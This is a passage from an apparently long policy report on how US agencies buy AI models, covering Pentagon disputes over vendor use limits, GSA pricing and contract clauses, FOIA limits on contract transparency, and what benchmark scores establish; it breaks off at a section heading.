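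- **OpenAI may relax the controls to keep its customer.** Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

The appeals court ruling may add to that pressure. The majority worried that a vendor's restrictions could make a model stop working during an operation. A filter that OpenAI runs and updates could cause this. Anthropic, by contrast, could not alter or switch off Claude after delivery. OpenAI's published clauses do not cover what happens if one of its filters interrupts an operation.

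### Should vendors decide?

The Pentagon mainly argues that military decisions belong to officials who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The appeals court majority similarly wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. Another argument is practical: if five vendors each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer might have to check five policies before planning an operation.

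Supporters of the Pentagon accept that companies may refuse its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that national security should not end judicial review, but argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of essential technology "reserves control over lawful military uses".

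Tillipman agrees that vendors should not settle these questions, but she wants Congress and the courts to settle them rather than the Pentagon alone. She calls the current system "regulation by contract" because the government negotiates rules with one company at a time instead of passing laws on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons. Those rules bind only the parties, who can change them without public debate. In her view, allowing "any lawful use" does not solve the problem, because the government acts on its own interpretation of what is lawful.

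Her case is strong on democratic grounds, but Congress may take years to act, and courts can rarely review a secret programme. In the meantime, a vendor's limit might be the only restriction beyond existing law. If current law already prevents the worst uses, a contractual ban would make little difference to the Pentagon or the public. If the law has fallen behind the technology, as Anthropic argued about surveillance, a contract could forbid something harmful that is still legal. The Pentagon's assurance that it had no such plans does not resolve this, because plans can change.

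OpenAI argues instead that other developers have weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, while its own technical controls give better protection. Lin's findings support part of this claim. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy, so the policy depended on the military's willingness to follow it. But OpenAI based its comparison on what it knew about Anthropic's contract, and it does not appear to have published any tests of how well its own controls work on classified networks.

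Better controls also don't settle who should choose the limits. If OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety stack, a private company can still decide which lawful requests to block, the power the Pentagon objected to in Anthropic's case. If the Pentagon can overrule OpenAI, the controls protect the public only as far as the Pentagon wants them to. Altman seemed to accept the Pentagon's view when he told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

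### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle. It does not appear to have published the text of any agreement. Hegseth's memo required "any lawful use" language in all AI contracts by 8 July, so the agreements probably contain it. It is unknown whether they also contain limits like OpenAI's. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but there is no public evidence that the others received or wanted them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's own May agreement kept the clauses it published in February and March.

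Having more suppliers reduces the influence of each one. Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because another company's model might overtake it. He said that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Anthropic's models, and found Grok faster than both. These are sensible reasons to use several models, but if OpenAI's filters block a request, an officer may be able to send it to Grok instead. In that case, the least restrictive model available would set the practical limit on what the military can do with AI.

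The eight companies also differ in how much control they have over how the military uses their products. OpenAI can run filters because its models stay in a cloud system that it helps to operate. Reflection develops open-weight models, and Nvidia publishes some alongside its chip business. If the Pentagon ran such a model on its own servers, the developer might be unable to monitor or block requests. Oracle and Amazon Web Services may mainly provide the computers on which other companies' models run, so their agreements might not govern the models' behaviour at all.

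## On what terms do civilian agencies buy AI?

Civilian agencies can buy AI models at prices that GSA negotiates with developers. For the first year, some models cost $1 or less. Since autumn 2026, agencies have paid OpenAI and Anthropic based on usage, at a discount of 50% or 40%. GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can compare models before buying, and has written a standard contract clause for AI. The clause lets the government test a model and stop using it. No publicly known government-wide rule requires a model to reach a particular benchmark score before agencies can buy it.

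### OneGov prices

GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025, according to Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools*. That August, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to agencies for $1 a year, and its rivals soon matched or undercut it. Google and xAI charged as little as $0.42 to $0.47 a year, and Microsoft offered its Copilot chatbot free for a year, according to 정 (2026), in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*.

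| Developer | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, until 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage until 31 December 2028, with no licence fee |
| Anthropic | $1 per user, until the end of October 2026 | 40% off usage |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, until 15 November 2026 | No successor appears to be public |

The new deals charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Suppose OpenAI's normal price were $10 per million tokens and a department used 2 billion tokens a month. At half price, it would pay $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, for a service that had cost it $1. OpenAI also waives a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. State, local and tribal governments can use the offer too.

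A model with a bigger discount is not necessarily cheaper. If Anthropic's normal price for a similar model were $8 per million tokens, a 40% discount would bring it to $4.80, compared with $5 for OpenAI's. One model may also use more tokens than another for the same job. The analyst firm Gartner, cited by Wilkinson, warned that customers find these costs hard to predict because vendors disclose little about how they count and bill tokens.

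GSA credits OneGov with saving nearly $1.7 billion, Will reported in September, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. The AI savings come to about $400 per employee. The true saving depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought. If GSA compared the $1 offers with full-price licences for everyone, it counted savings on many licences that agencies would never have paid for.

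The introductory offers also helped make agencies dependent on the products. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compared the cheap AI deals to the "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s. By September 2026, more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. The new deals require no minimum purchase, so an agency can leave without a penalty, but it may have to retrain its staff and rebuild software that relies on the model.

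According to Bot Mutiny, GSA's online summary of the OpenAI agreement also lists some protections for buyers. OpenAI must offer "most-favored" pricing, which normally means a price at least as good as comparable customers get. It must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and the agreement has a checkpoint after one year to assess progress. None of the listed terms sets a standard for how well ChatGPT must work.

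### Trying models on USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free "evaluation suite" where federal staff could chat with models, write code and summarise documents. One official said this would help them find useful tools "prior to making procurement decisions". According to *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), agencies can also run standard tests on several commercial models, compare the outputs, and export the results for internal review or outside audit. For example, a benefits office could give three models the same 200 letters and count how often each correctly identified what the applicant wanted.

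GSA said when it launched USAi that the platform was available to all federal agencies. But its later budget documents reported 15 pilot agencies and a "substantial" waiting list, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026).

In September 2026, GSA began charging agencies a platform fee plus the cost of the models, which may discourage them from testing models before buying. OpenAI's OneGov deal has no platform fee, so an agency that already prefers ChatGPT can save money by buying it directly without comparing it to other models.

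GSA's main argument for the paid version of USAi is convenience. Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, said GSA handles the "boring" work of acquisition and testing so that other agencies can "rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). He said this spares them a security approval process that takes months. Central testing avoids a lot of duplicated work, but GSA can't easily find out whether a model understands, for instance, another agency's disability forms, so that agency still needs to test the model on its own work.

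### The memorandum with CAISI

On 18 March 2026, GSA and CAISI announced a memorandum of understanding to improve testing on USAi. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) and GSA's own announcement, the work has four parts:

- **Benchmarks.** CAISI helps GSA choose benchmarks and interpret the results. If two models scored 90% and 92% on a test of 100 questions, CAISI could explain that the gap might be due to chance.
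- **Real workflows.** The two agencies test models on tasks that federal employees actually do.
- **Guidance before deployment.** They write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use to assess a model.
- **Measurement afterwards.** They develop tools for agencies to track how well a model performs once staff are using it.

The two announcements describe help for buyers, but neither mentions a minimum score, a requirement to follow the guidelines, or any power for CAISI to stop a purchase. They also don't mention sharing the results of CAISI's confidential tests of unreleased models, which could be some of the most useful information it has.

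As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published a guideline, checklist or test result under the memorandum. Whitman had already described USAi's standard tests and side-by-side comparisons in September 2025, so they are not evidence of progress. He also wrote then that GSA was preparing joint evaluations with the Commerce Department's testers, so the idea is at least 14 months old. The two agencies may have produced tools for internal use, but Bracken's October report on USAi, which discusses testing, does not mention CAISI.

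### The draft clause of March 2026

In March 2026, GSA released a draft clause for its AI contracts and planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the release came soon after the government's break with Anthropic over permitted uses.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have licensed agencies to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", similar to the Pentagon's policy of accepting no vendor limits on lawful uses. The draft would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though this would not have required the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

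The effect of that limit would have depended on how the vendor blocked a request. Suppose a public health agency asked for a summary of research on a dangerous virus. If a separate filter blocked the request under the vendor's own policy, the vendor would probably have had to switch the filter off. If the model itself had learned to refuse, the vendor could have argued that only retraining would stop the refusals and that the clause did not require retraining.

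The draft would have allowed an agency and a vendor to revise the paragraph on licences and refusals in an individual order, but not the paragraphs on documentation and testing. It therefore protected the government's right to test more firmly than its right to unrestricted use.

The testing terms gave the government broad powers:

- It could test the system at any time, with its own benchmarks, for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and anything else it chose.
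- The vendor had to supply the tools to run those tests automatically.
- The government did not have to show the vendor the questions or methods.
- If it found a problem, it could suspend use until the vendor fixed it.

Secret questions are harder to train for, but a vendor whose product was suspended might have been unable to check whether the test was fair. The draft also set no passing score and did not require any agency to run a test.

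Vendors would also have had to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used to perform it. On request, they would have had to provide existing documents on matters such as known biases, performance and testing methods, which the government would normally have kept confidential. They would have had to use reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new version before it replaced the old one. They would have been barred from training models for other customers on government data, and required to delete that data when the contract ended.

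### Objections and the final clause

Companies objected to the cost and reach of the clause. A contractor reselling another company's model would have been responsible for that company's compliance, even if the contractor had little control over the model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned in its comments, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that "serious deficiencies" in the draft would undermine its aims.

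In June, GSA published a revised draft of its AI contract clause that narrowed the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and added protection for trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but said that developers of open-weight models could not realistically meet the duties that contractors would have to pass on to them (PSC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had serious objections (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

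Civil-society groups focused on the "unbiased AI principles" from a July 2025 executive order, which requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The March draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. The groups feared that officials could use such terms to punish vendors for answers the officials disliked. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Tillipman calling the requirement "unworkable", both technically and as a contract term.

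GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets the agency change its standard contract terms before it completes formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The table compares it with the March draft and is based mainly on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

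| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI sold to the government or used by contractors in their work | Normally only language models that the government is buying |
| Neutrality | No intentional "partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Testing | Government may test at any time | Government may run automated assessments, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
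| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Weaker safeguards or more bias after a change | Vendor gives notice within seven days | Same deadline, for material changes |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | "Reasonable" costs, if it broke the unbiased AI principles | No more than 25% of the affected order |

Will's account of the final clause does not mention a ban on refusals based on vendor policy. If GSA has dropped the ban, developers can probably keep more of their usual limits when they sell to civilian agencies. However, the clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy, so a company can't use its terms of service to avoid government testing.

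The critics were relieved but not fully satisfied. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, said the final version left less room for "political weaponization". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The unclear wording matters because the government can suspend a model at any time. If an official disliked a model's answer about climate policy, the official might call it ideological, and the vendor would have no published standard to cite in its defence.

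GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. Contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. GSA announced the OpenAI agreement about three weeks before it issued the final clause. That agreement includes GSA's "AI terms and conditions", but it is unclear which version.

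### What the budget office requires

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for agencies in three main memoranda. M-25-21, of April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where a system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before such a use begins, the agency must test the system and assess its likely effects, and afterwards it must keep monitoring it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing.

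GSA's plan for following M-25-21 requires an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and real-world test results before deployment. One of GSA's high-impact systems is the face-matching tool in Login.gov, which checks the identity of people who use government websites. A chatbot that helps GSA staff summarise meetings is in a lower tier.

M-25-21 also requires most civilian agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. An inventory may show that an agency uses a chatbot to sort complaints, but it does not include contracts or full test results.

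M-25-22, issued the same day, covers purchasing. It encourages agencies to test products as far as is practical when choosing between bids, and to write contracts that let them monitor performance. Vendors need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its non-public data.

The December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 implements the order on unbiased AI. Agencies that buy a language model must get basic documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's abilities, limits and risks. They must also have a way to report outputs that break the order's principles. Vendors can meet much of the documentation requirement with material they already publish, so the memorandum may not produce much new information about the most widely used models.

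### When is testing a condition of purchase?

| Stage | Is testing required? | What a bad result can do |
|---|---|---|
| GSA negotiates a OneGov price | No model test in the published terms | No stated effect |
| An agency compares models on USAi | No | The agency may choose another model |
| An agency chooses between bids | Encouraged where practicable | The agency may reject a bid |
| An agency starts a high-impact use | Yes, unless waived | The agency may have to fix the problem or abandon the use |
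| Staff use the model under GSA's clause | Monitoring required for high-impact uses; otherwise optional | The agency may suspend the model |

The firmest testing requirement therefore applies when an agency uses a model, not when it buys one. An agency could buy Claude for its whole staff without running a benchmark, then have to test it before using it to help decide who receives disability payments. This makes some sense because a model that is safe for drafting emails can be dangerous for deciding claims. But by the time the agency runs the test, it may already have paid for staff training and software built around the model, which would make it more reluctant to reject the model.

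The budget office's rules let agencies make testing a condition of a purchase but leave the tasks and the passing score to each agency. For example, a tax office could require bidders to extract the correct figures from at least 475 of 500 sample forms.

Cloud services do face a compulsory security check, usually through a programme called FedRAMP. The check covers things like how a company controls access to government data, so a service could pass even if its model often invented facts. Dudley also found a conflict of interest, because the companies under review pay the supposedly independent assessors.

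## How much of a procurement contract can outsiders see?

Outsiders can usually find out that an AI contract exists, who won it and how much money the agency has committed so far, but they can rarely read its terms. For OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, the public notice lists a value of $200 million, while the spending record lists $1,999,999. Neither mentions any limit on how the military may use the models. Congress and federal auditors can demand more information, but some of the data that the Pentagon gives Congress about such agreements has been wrong.

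### Following one agreement

The table follows OpenAI's agreement of June 2025, number HQ0883-25-9-0012, through the places where an outsider might look.

| Where to look | What appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's daily contract notice | Company, type of agreement, $200 million value, $1,999,998 committed | Products, permitted uses, whether rivals competed |
| Procurement records on SAM.gov, and commercial copies | Money committed, dates, a "competed" label | The $200 million ceiling and all of the terms |
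| USAspending.gov, the main public site for federal spending | Often nothing, because the Pentagon leaves out most OTs | |
| Solicitation notices | No notice linked to the award | What the Pentagon asked for and how it chose |
| Annual reports to Congress | Data on the Pentagon's prototype OTs | Apparently, the terms of individual agreements |
| A FOIA request | Much of the paperwork, after a lawsuit | Redacted passages, including those on oversight |

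OpenAI's award first appeared in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The notice's phrase "warfighting and enterprise domains" could cover both a payroll chatbot and a targeting tool. A month later, a CDAO press release called the four companies' deals "contract awards", so readers needed the daily notice to learn that OpenAI's was an other transaction (OT) agreement.

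The notice also misled at least one specialist. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the award with large technology contracts that guarantee only a small part of their headline value, a reasonable reading because the $200 million agreement was due to end in about a year. Nine months later, the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under it. An OpenAI official also told the outlet that all uses had to follow the company's policies, which banned "the development or use of weapons", but outsiders could not check whether the agreement included that ban.

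The spending record has different gaps. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, so a search for AI deals above $100 million would miss it. The Pentagon's notice placed most of the work in the Washington area, but the record lists a location in Las Vegas. These differences may reflect ordinary data-entry choices, such as recording only the money committed so far.

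The record labels the agreement "competed" but links to no solicitation and lists the number of bidders as "not applicable". The label could affect a later production deal. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Pentagon can give a successful prototype developer such a deal without a new competition, but only if it awarded the prototype competitively. If OpenAI got one this way, its rivals would have good reason to ask how the Pentagon ran the 2025 competition.

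Even less information is public about smaller deals. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* describes OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with Cyber Command only as "AI PLATFORM TRAINING". The Pentagon's daily notices have generally covered only contracts of at least $7.5 million, so a database entry may be the only official announcement of a deal this size.

FOIA produced far more, but only after The Intercept sued. Requesters who don't sue may wait a long time. *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064* (Cox, 2024) is a request for a copy of a Pentagon contract with Scale AI, filed after the Navy said the defence secretary's office should have it. The office received the request on 6 December 2024, and its response was due on 7 January 2025. Officials later estimated they would finish by 23 April. The public log ends with that estimate and shows no documents released.

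### How an ordinary contract differs

The Pentagon's notices for the same day in June 2025 include information about competition for several ordinary contracts, but not for OpenAI's. The Pentagon disclosed that it had received 12 offers for a $2.18 billion contract to replace aircraft electronics. It also disclosed that it had awarded a contract for research on quantum sensors without competition, and it cited the legal exception it had used.

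Another entry lists a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks, which Booz Allen Hamilton received without competition under the exception for follow-on work from OT prototypes.

Agencies must also generally publish a notice before seeking bids for an ordinary contract worth more than $25,000, and publish their reasons if they skip open competition. Because of this requirement, Alder could read the health department's reasons for buying Claude without competition. The law on prototype OTs requires competition "to the maximum extent practicable" but does not impose the same notice rules.

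Agencies do not usually publish the signed text of an ordinary contract either, but much of it consists of standard clauses that anyone can look up. If a contract includes the standard clause on termination for convenience, for instance, a reader can find out exactly what the government may do. In an OT, the parties start with what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper", so a reader can learn very little from a heading such as "System Oversight".

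Records of ordinary contracts have problems too. GAO found that none of 24 major agencies met all of the budget office's requirements for checking procurement data, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. GAO also found that GSA had no plan or timeline for modernising the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the database where agencies record both contracts and OTs.

### What the law lets agencies withhold

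An agency normally has 20 working days to respond to a FOIA request. If an exemption covers part of a document, the agency must still release any other part that it can reasonably separate. Three grounds for withholding matter most for AI contracts.

#### Classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national security. Judges can inspect the documents themselves, a power Congress confirmed in 1974 after the Supreme Court restricted it in *EPA v. Mink*. Judges still usually defer to the agency. In *Wolf v. CIA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency's explanation is sufficient if it appears "logical" or "plausible".

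#### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. For decades, most courts followed *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), which often required an agency to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store received from food stamp purchases. The court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

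This makes redactions easier to defend. If OpenAI never discloses what it charges for an engineer's time, and the Pentagon promised to keep the figure private, the Pentagon no longer has to prove that a rival could use it to win business. But the exemption still has limits:

- The information must come from outside the government. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that details of the Federal Reserve's own loans did not meet this test. By the same reasoning, a requirement that the Pentagon wrote itself may not count as a vendor's business information. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the disputed language on "minimal refusal rates", for example.
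- The owner must actually keep it private. A company would struggle to claim confidentiality for a clause on its own website.
- Since 2016, agencies have generally had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), an appeals court took this to mean harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. That brings back part of the question that *Argus Leader* had removed.

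#### Information submitted for an OT

Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that another law keeps secret. For OTs, section 4021(i) of Title 10 protects proposals and their supporting documents, along with business plans and technical information submitted in confidence, for five years after the Pentagon receives them. The section is part of the law on research OTs, but the Pentagon makes prototype OTs under the same authority. If OpenAI submitted its proposal in May 2025, the protection would last until May 2030. Exemption 4 might still apply after that.

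Section 4021(i) covers what a company submits, so it does not automatically cover the negotiated agreement. Its reach can be less clear when the agreement incorporates parts of the proposal, such as the company's testing plan. A separate law protects proposals for ordinary defence contracts, but only until the contract incorporates them. Section 4021(i) has no such exception. The Pentagon might therefore have to release a testing plan in an ordinary contract, unless another exemption applied, but be able to withhold the same plan in an OT.

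### What GAO found in the data

GAO has repeatedly found gaps in the public data on OTs, and mistakes in what the Pentagon told Congress:

- In November 2023, GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023) identified more than $40 billion in OTs across the government that agencies had not reported to USAspending.gov.
- In September 2025, GAO reported that the Pentagon had given Congress a list of 48 ordinary production contracts that grew out of prototype OTs in fiscal year 2023. Only seven were actually ordinary contracts, and most of the rest were OTs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form used to collect the data.
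- The same report found that 395 of 2,431 records on consortium projects, or 16%, named the organisation that managed the consortium instead of the company doing the work.
- In March 2026, Arkin (2026), in *Federal Information Transparency*, told a Senate committee that the Pentagon had reported $77.5 billion in OTs on SAM.gov for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 but not on USAspending.gov.

The $77.5 billion is probably most of the Pentagon's OT spending in that period, because GAO put prototype and production OTs at $62.9 billion for the first four of those years. The consortium errors don't affect the four AI awards of 2025, which went directly to the companies. But a search for a developer's name could miss a project it worked on through a consortium.

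The gap on USAspending.gov exists partly because officials disagree about the law. The 2006 law that created the site does not mention OTs. The White House budget office advised agencies to report an OT as the type of funding it most resembles, but the Treasury, which runs the site, did not believe agencies should report OTs at all.

The Congressional Record's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* gives the text of H.R. 2069, a bill that would require agencies to report OTs on the site. Both chambers passed it, the Senate unanimously, and the Office of Senator Joni Ernst's *Senate Unanimously Passes Ernst's Bipartisan Stop Secret Spending Act* announced that it was going to the president. It is unclear whether the bill has become law. QuorumCivic's *Congress demands federal agencies reveal hidden spending deals* describes the bill's three-year deadline and annual reports explaining any spending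 that agencies still leave out.

Supporters somewhat overstate the problem. The Office of Representative Goodlander's *Goodlander Backed Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Corruption* calls the $77.5 billion "secret spending", although GAO found it on another public website. The bill would make the money easier to find, but QuorumCivic's summary does not mention publishing the agreements themselves, and OpenAI's entry on the new site might still show $1,999,999.

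### Two cases of concealment

Agencies can remove even ordinary contracts from public view. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reported that the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts had disappeared. One was a $142 million contract with the staffing company ECS Federal for analysing drone and satellite surveillance under Project Maven, the programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Another, worth $52.25 million, was for collecting open-source and commercially available data.

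A defence official justified the deletion by citing two provisions of the FAR. One lists records that agencies can keep out of the database, including those that would compromise national security. The other exempts agencies that are not subject to the FAR. The Pentagon would not say which agency that meant or whether the security provision applied. It may have had a good reason for the deletion, but Poulson had reported the details three years earlier, and the nonprofit Tech Inquiry had saved copies. So the deletion probably did more to hide the contracts from newcomers than from a foreign intelligence service.

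In the second, much smaller case, the Air Force Research Laboratory paid Ask Sage $109,490 for what a December 2023 record called a "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that the laboratory answered a FOIA request with page after page of full redactions, although the work was unclassified. Exemption 1 covers only classified information, so the laboratory would have needed another ground, such as business confidentiality. That might justify hiding Ask Sage's methods, but it less clearly justifies hiding why the laboratory bought the product.

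### What Congress and auditors can see

FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, and committees can issue subpoenas or hold closed briefings on classified programmes. Individual members have much less power. Senator Warren sits on the Armed Services Committee, but she belongs to the minority party and cannot issue a subpoena on her own. In September 2025, she wrote to Hegseth to question the award to xAI after its Grok model produced antisemitic posts. She was still complaining about the Pentagon's secrecy in July 2026.

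GAO has a legal right to see agency records and, in some cases, company records. A prototype OT that provides for payments of more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the companies' records. Officials can waive this requirement if they notify Congress, and it doesn't apply to a company that had no other agreement allowing government audits in the previous year. It is unclear how the rule applies to OpenAI, because its agreement has a ceiling of $200 million but the government had committed only about $2 million. If the threshold depends on money already committed, a company could stay below it for a long time.

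After members of Congress raised concerns about federal AI purchases, GAO reviewed 13 purchases in depth at the Pentagon, GSA, and the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. It examined how agencies buy AI, what difficulties they face and how well they share lessons. Such a review can reveal problems that no single contract would show, but the public can't learn from it what a particular vendor agreed to.

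Inspectors general can see their own agency's records and subpoena documents from contractors. The defence secretary can block some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general, such as those involving sensitive operations or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress. According to GAO, the inspector general had also found that poor data limited what the Pentagon knew about its OTs.

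*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, argues that even basic facts about military AI are often hidden from both Congress and the public. The Pentagon keeps its inventories of AI projects secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. The report also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from vendors to check how well their systems work. If a company never supplied its test data, an auditor would not find it even with full access to the Pentagon's files.

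### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for its redactions, and OTs raise another concern. GAO has found that some companies new to military work worry about losing control of their intellectual property. These companies might submit less detail, or not apply at all, if rivals could obtain their proposals through FOIA. These reasons for secrecy are more convincing for some types of contract terms than for others.

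#### Price

There is little reason to hide the total price of an AI service. GSA (2025) publicised OpenAI's $1 price, and rivals still made their own offers. Detailed prices are more sensitive, because a rival that knew what a company charged for each task could underbid it. In two cases brought by McDonnell Douglas, decided in 1999 and 2004, the D.C. Circuit blocked the release of some prices of this kind, even under the stricter test for withholding that applied before *Argus Leader*.

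But price secrecy can also cost the government money. Toh and Ayoub explain that contractors must give the Pentagon certified cost data on some large contracts where competition is weak. Congress has raised the threshold for this requirement from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million in 2025, and exempts companies that do not normally work with the military. Toh and Ayoub cite TransDigm, a parts supplier that avoided the requirement on 95% of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits. Where the Pentagon can't see a company's costs, published prices would at least let it compare its own price with what other customers pay.

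#### Security details

The redacted "System Oversight" section could include details that would help an attacker, such as how OpenAI's engineers connect to a classified network or which events set off an alarm. The case for secrecy is strongest for these details, but it does not justify hiding whether OpenAI may investigate suspected misuse, which the section could also cover. FOIA requires the government to release the harmless parts if it can separate them.

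#### Limits on use

There is much less reason to keep general limits on use secret. OpenAI published several of its own limits, and the Pentagon still signed another agreement with the company two months later.

An enemy might still benefit from knowing about a narrow exception, such as permission to use a model in a particular weapon. The parties could put the exception in a classified annex and publish the general rule. A vendor may also fear that its staff or customers will object to the terms, but avoiding criticism is a poor reason to keep a government contract secret.

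Voluntary disclosure also has limits. OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, so readers can't tell whether an unpublished clause weakens them.

#### Test results

Military test results can be more dangerous to publish than ordinary benchmark scores. If a report showed that a model misidentified 30% of vehicles in fog, an enemy could move its vehicles on foggy days. Publishing a contract's testing terms is much less risky, because they could state who runs the tests, whether there is a minimum score and what happens if the model fails without revealing any weakness. The redacted testing section in the OpenAI amendment that The Intercept obtained may contain such terms.

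## What does a benchmark score establish?

A benchmark score establishes how one version of a model did on one set of tasks under one set of test conditions. It can predict how the model will do in a benefits office or a military headquarters only if the tasks resemble the real work and the agency gets the version that evaluators tested. Even a model that passes every one of a few hundred tests could still fail thousands of times a day on a busy system. A score also can't establish who uses a model, for what purpose or under whose authority.

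### From test items to a claim about real use

Suppose a veterans' agency wants a model to summarise medical records. Evaluators collect 400 records, write a question about each, and find that the model answers 92% of the questions correctly. An official then writes in a briefing that the model "reads medical records with 92% accuracy". The official has extended a result from 400 records, tested on one day, to every record the agency will ever process.

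*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports the claim based on it. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so CAISI's private tests may be better or worse. But a buyer has little reason to assume that a published score is valid.

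#### Tasks that don't resemble the work

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Many used exam questions or invented puzzles, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers, such as those in a department's accounts.

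Even suitable test questions are only a sample. NIST's *New Report* introduces NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions from which the test could have come. If a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy on that run is 90%, but its generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An agency choosing between them usually needs to know their generalized accuracy, because its staff will be asking questions that aren't in the test.

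#### Answers the model has already seen

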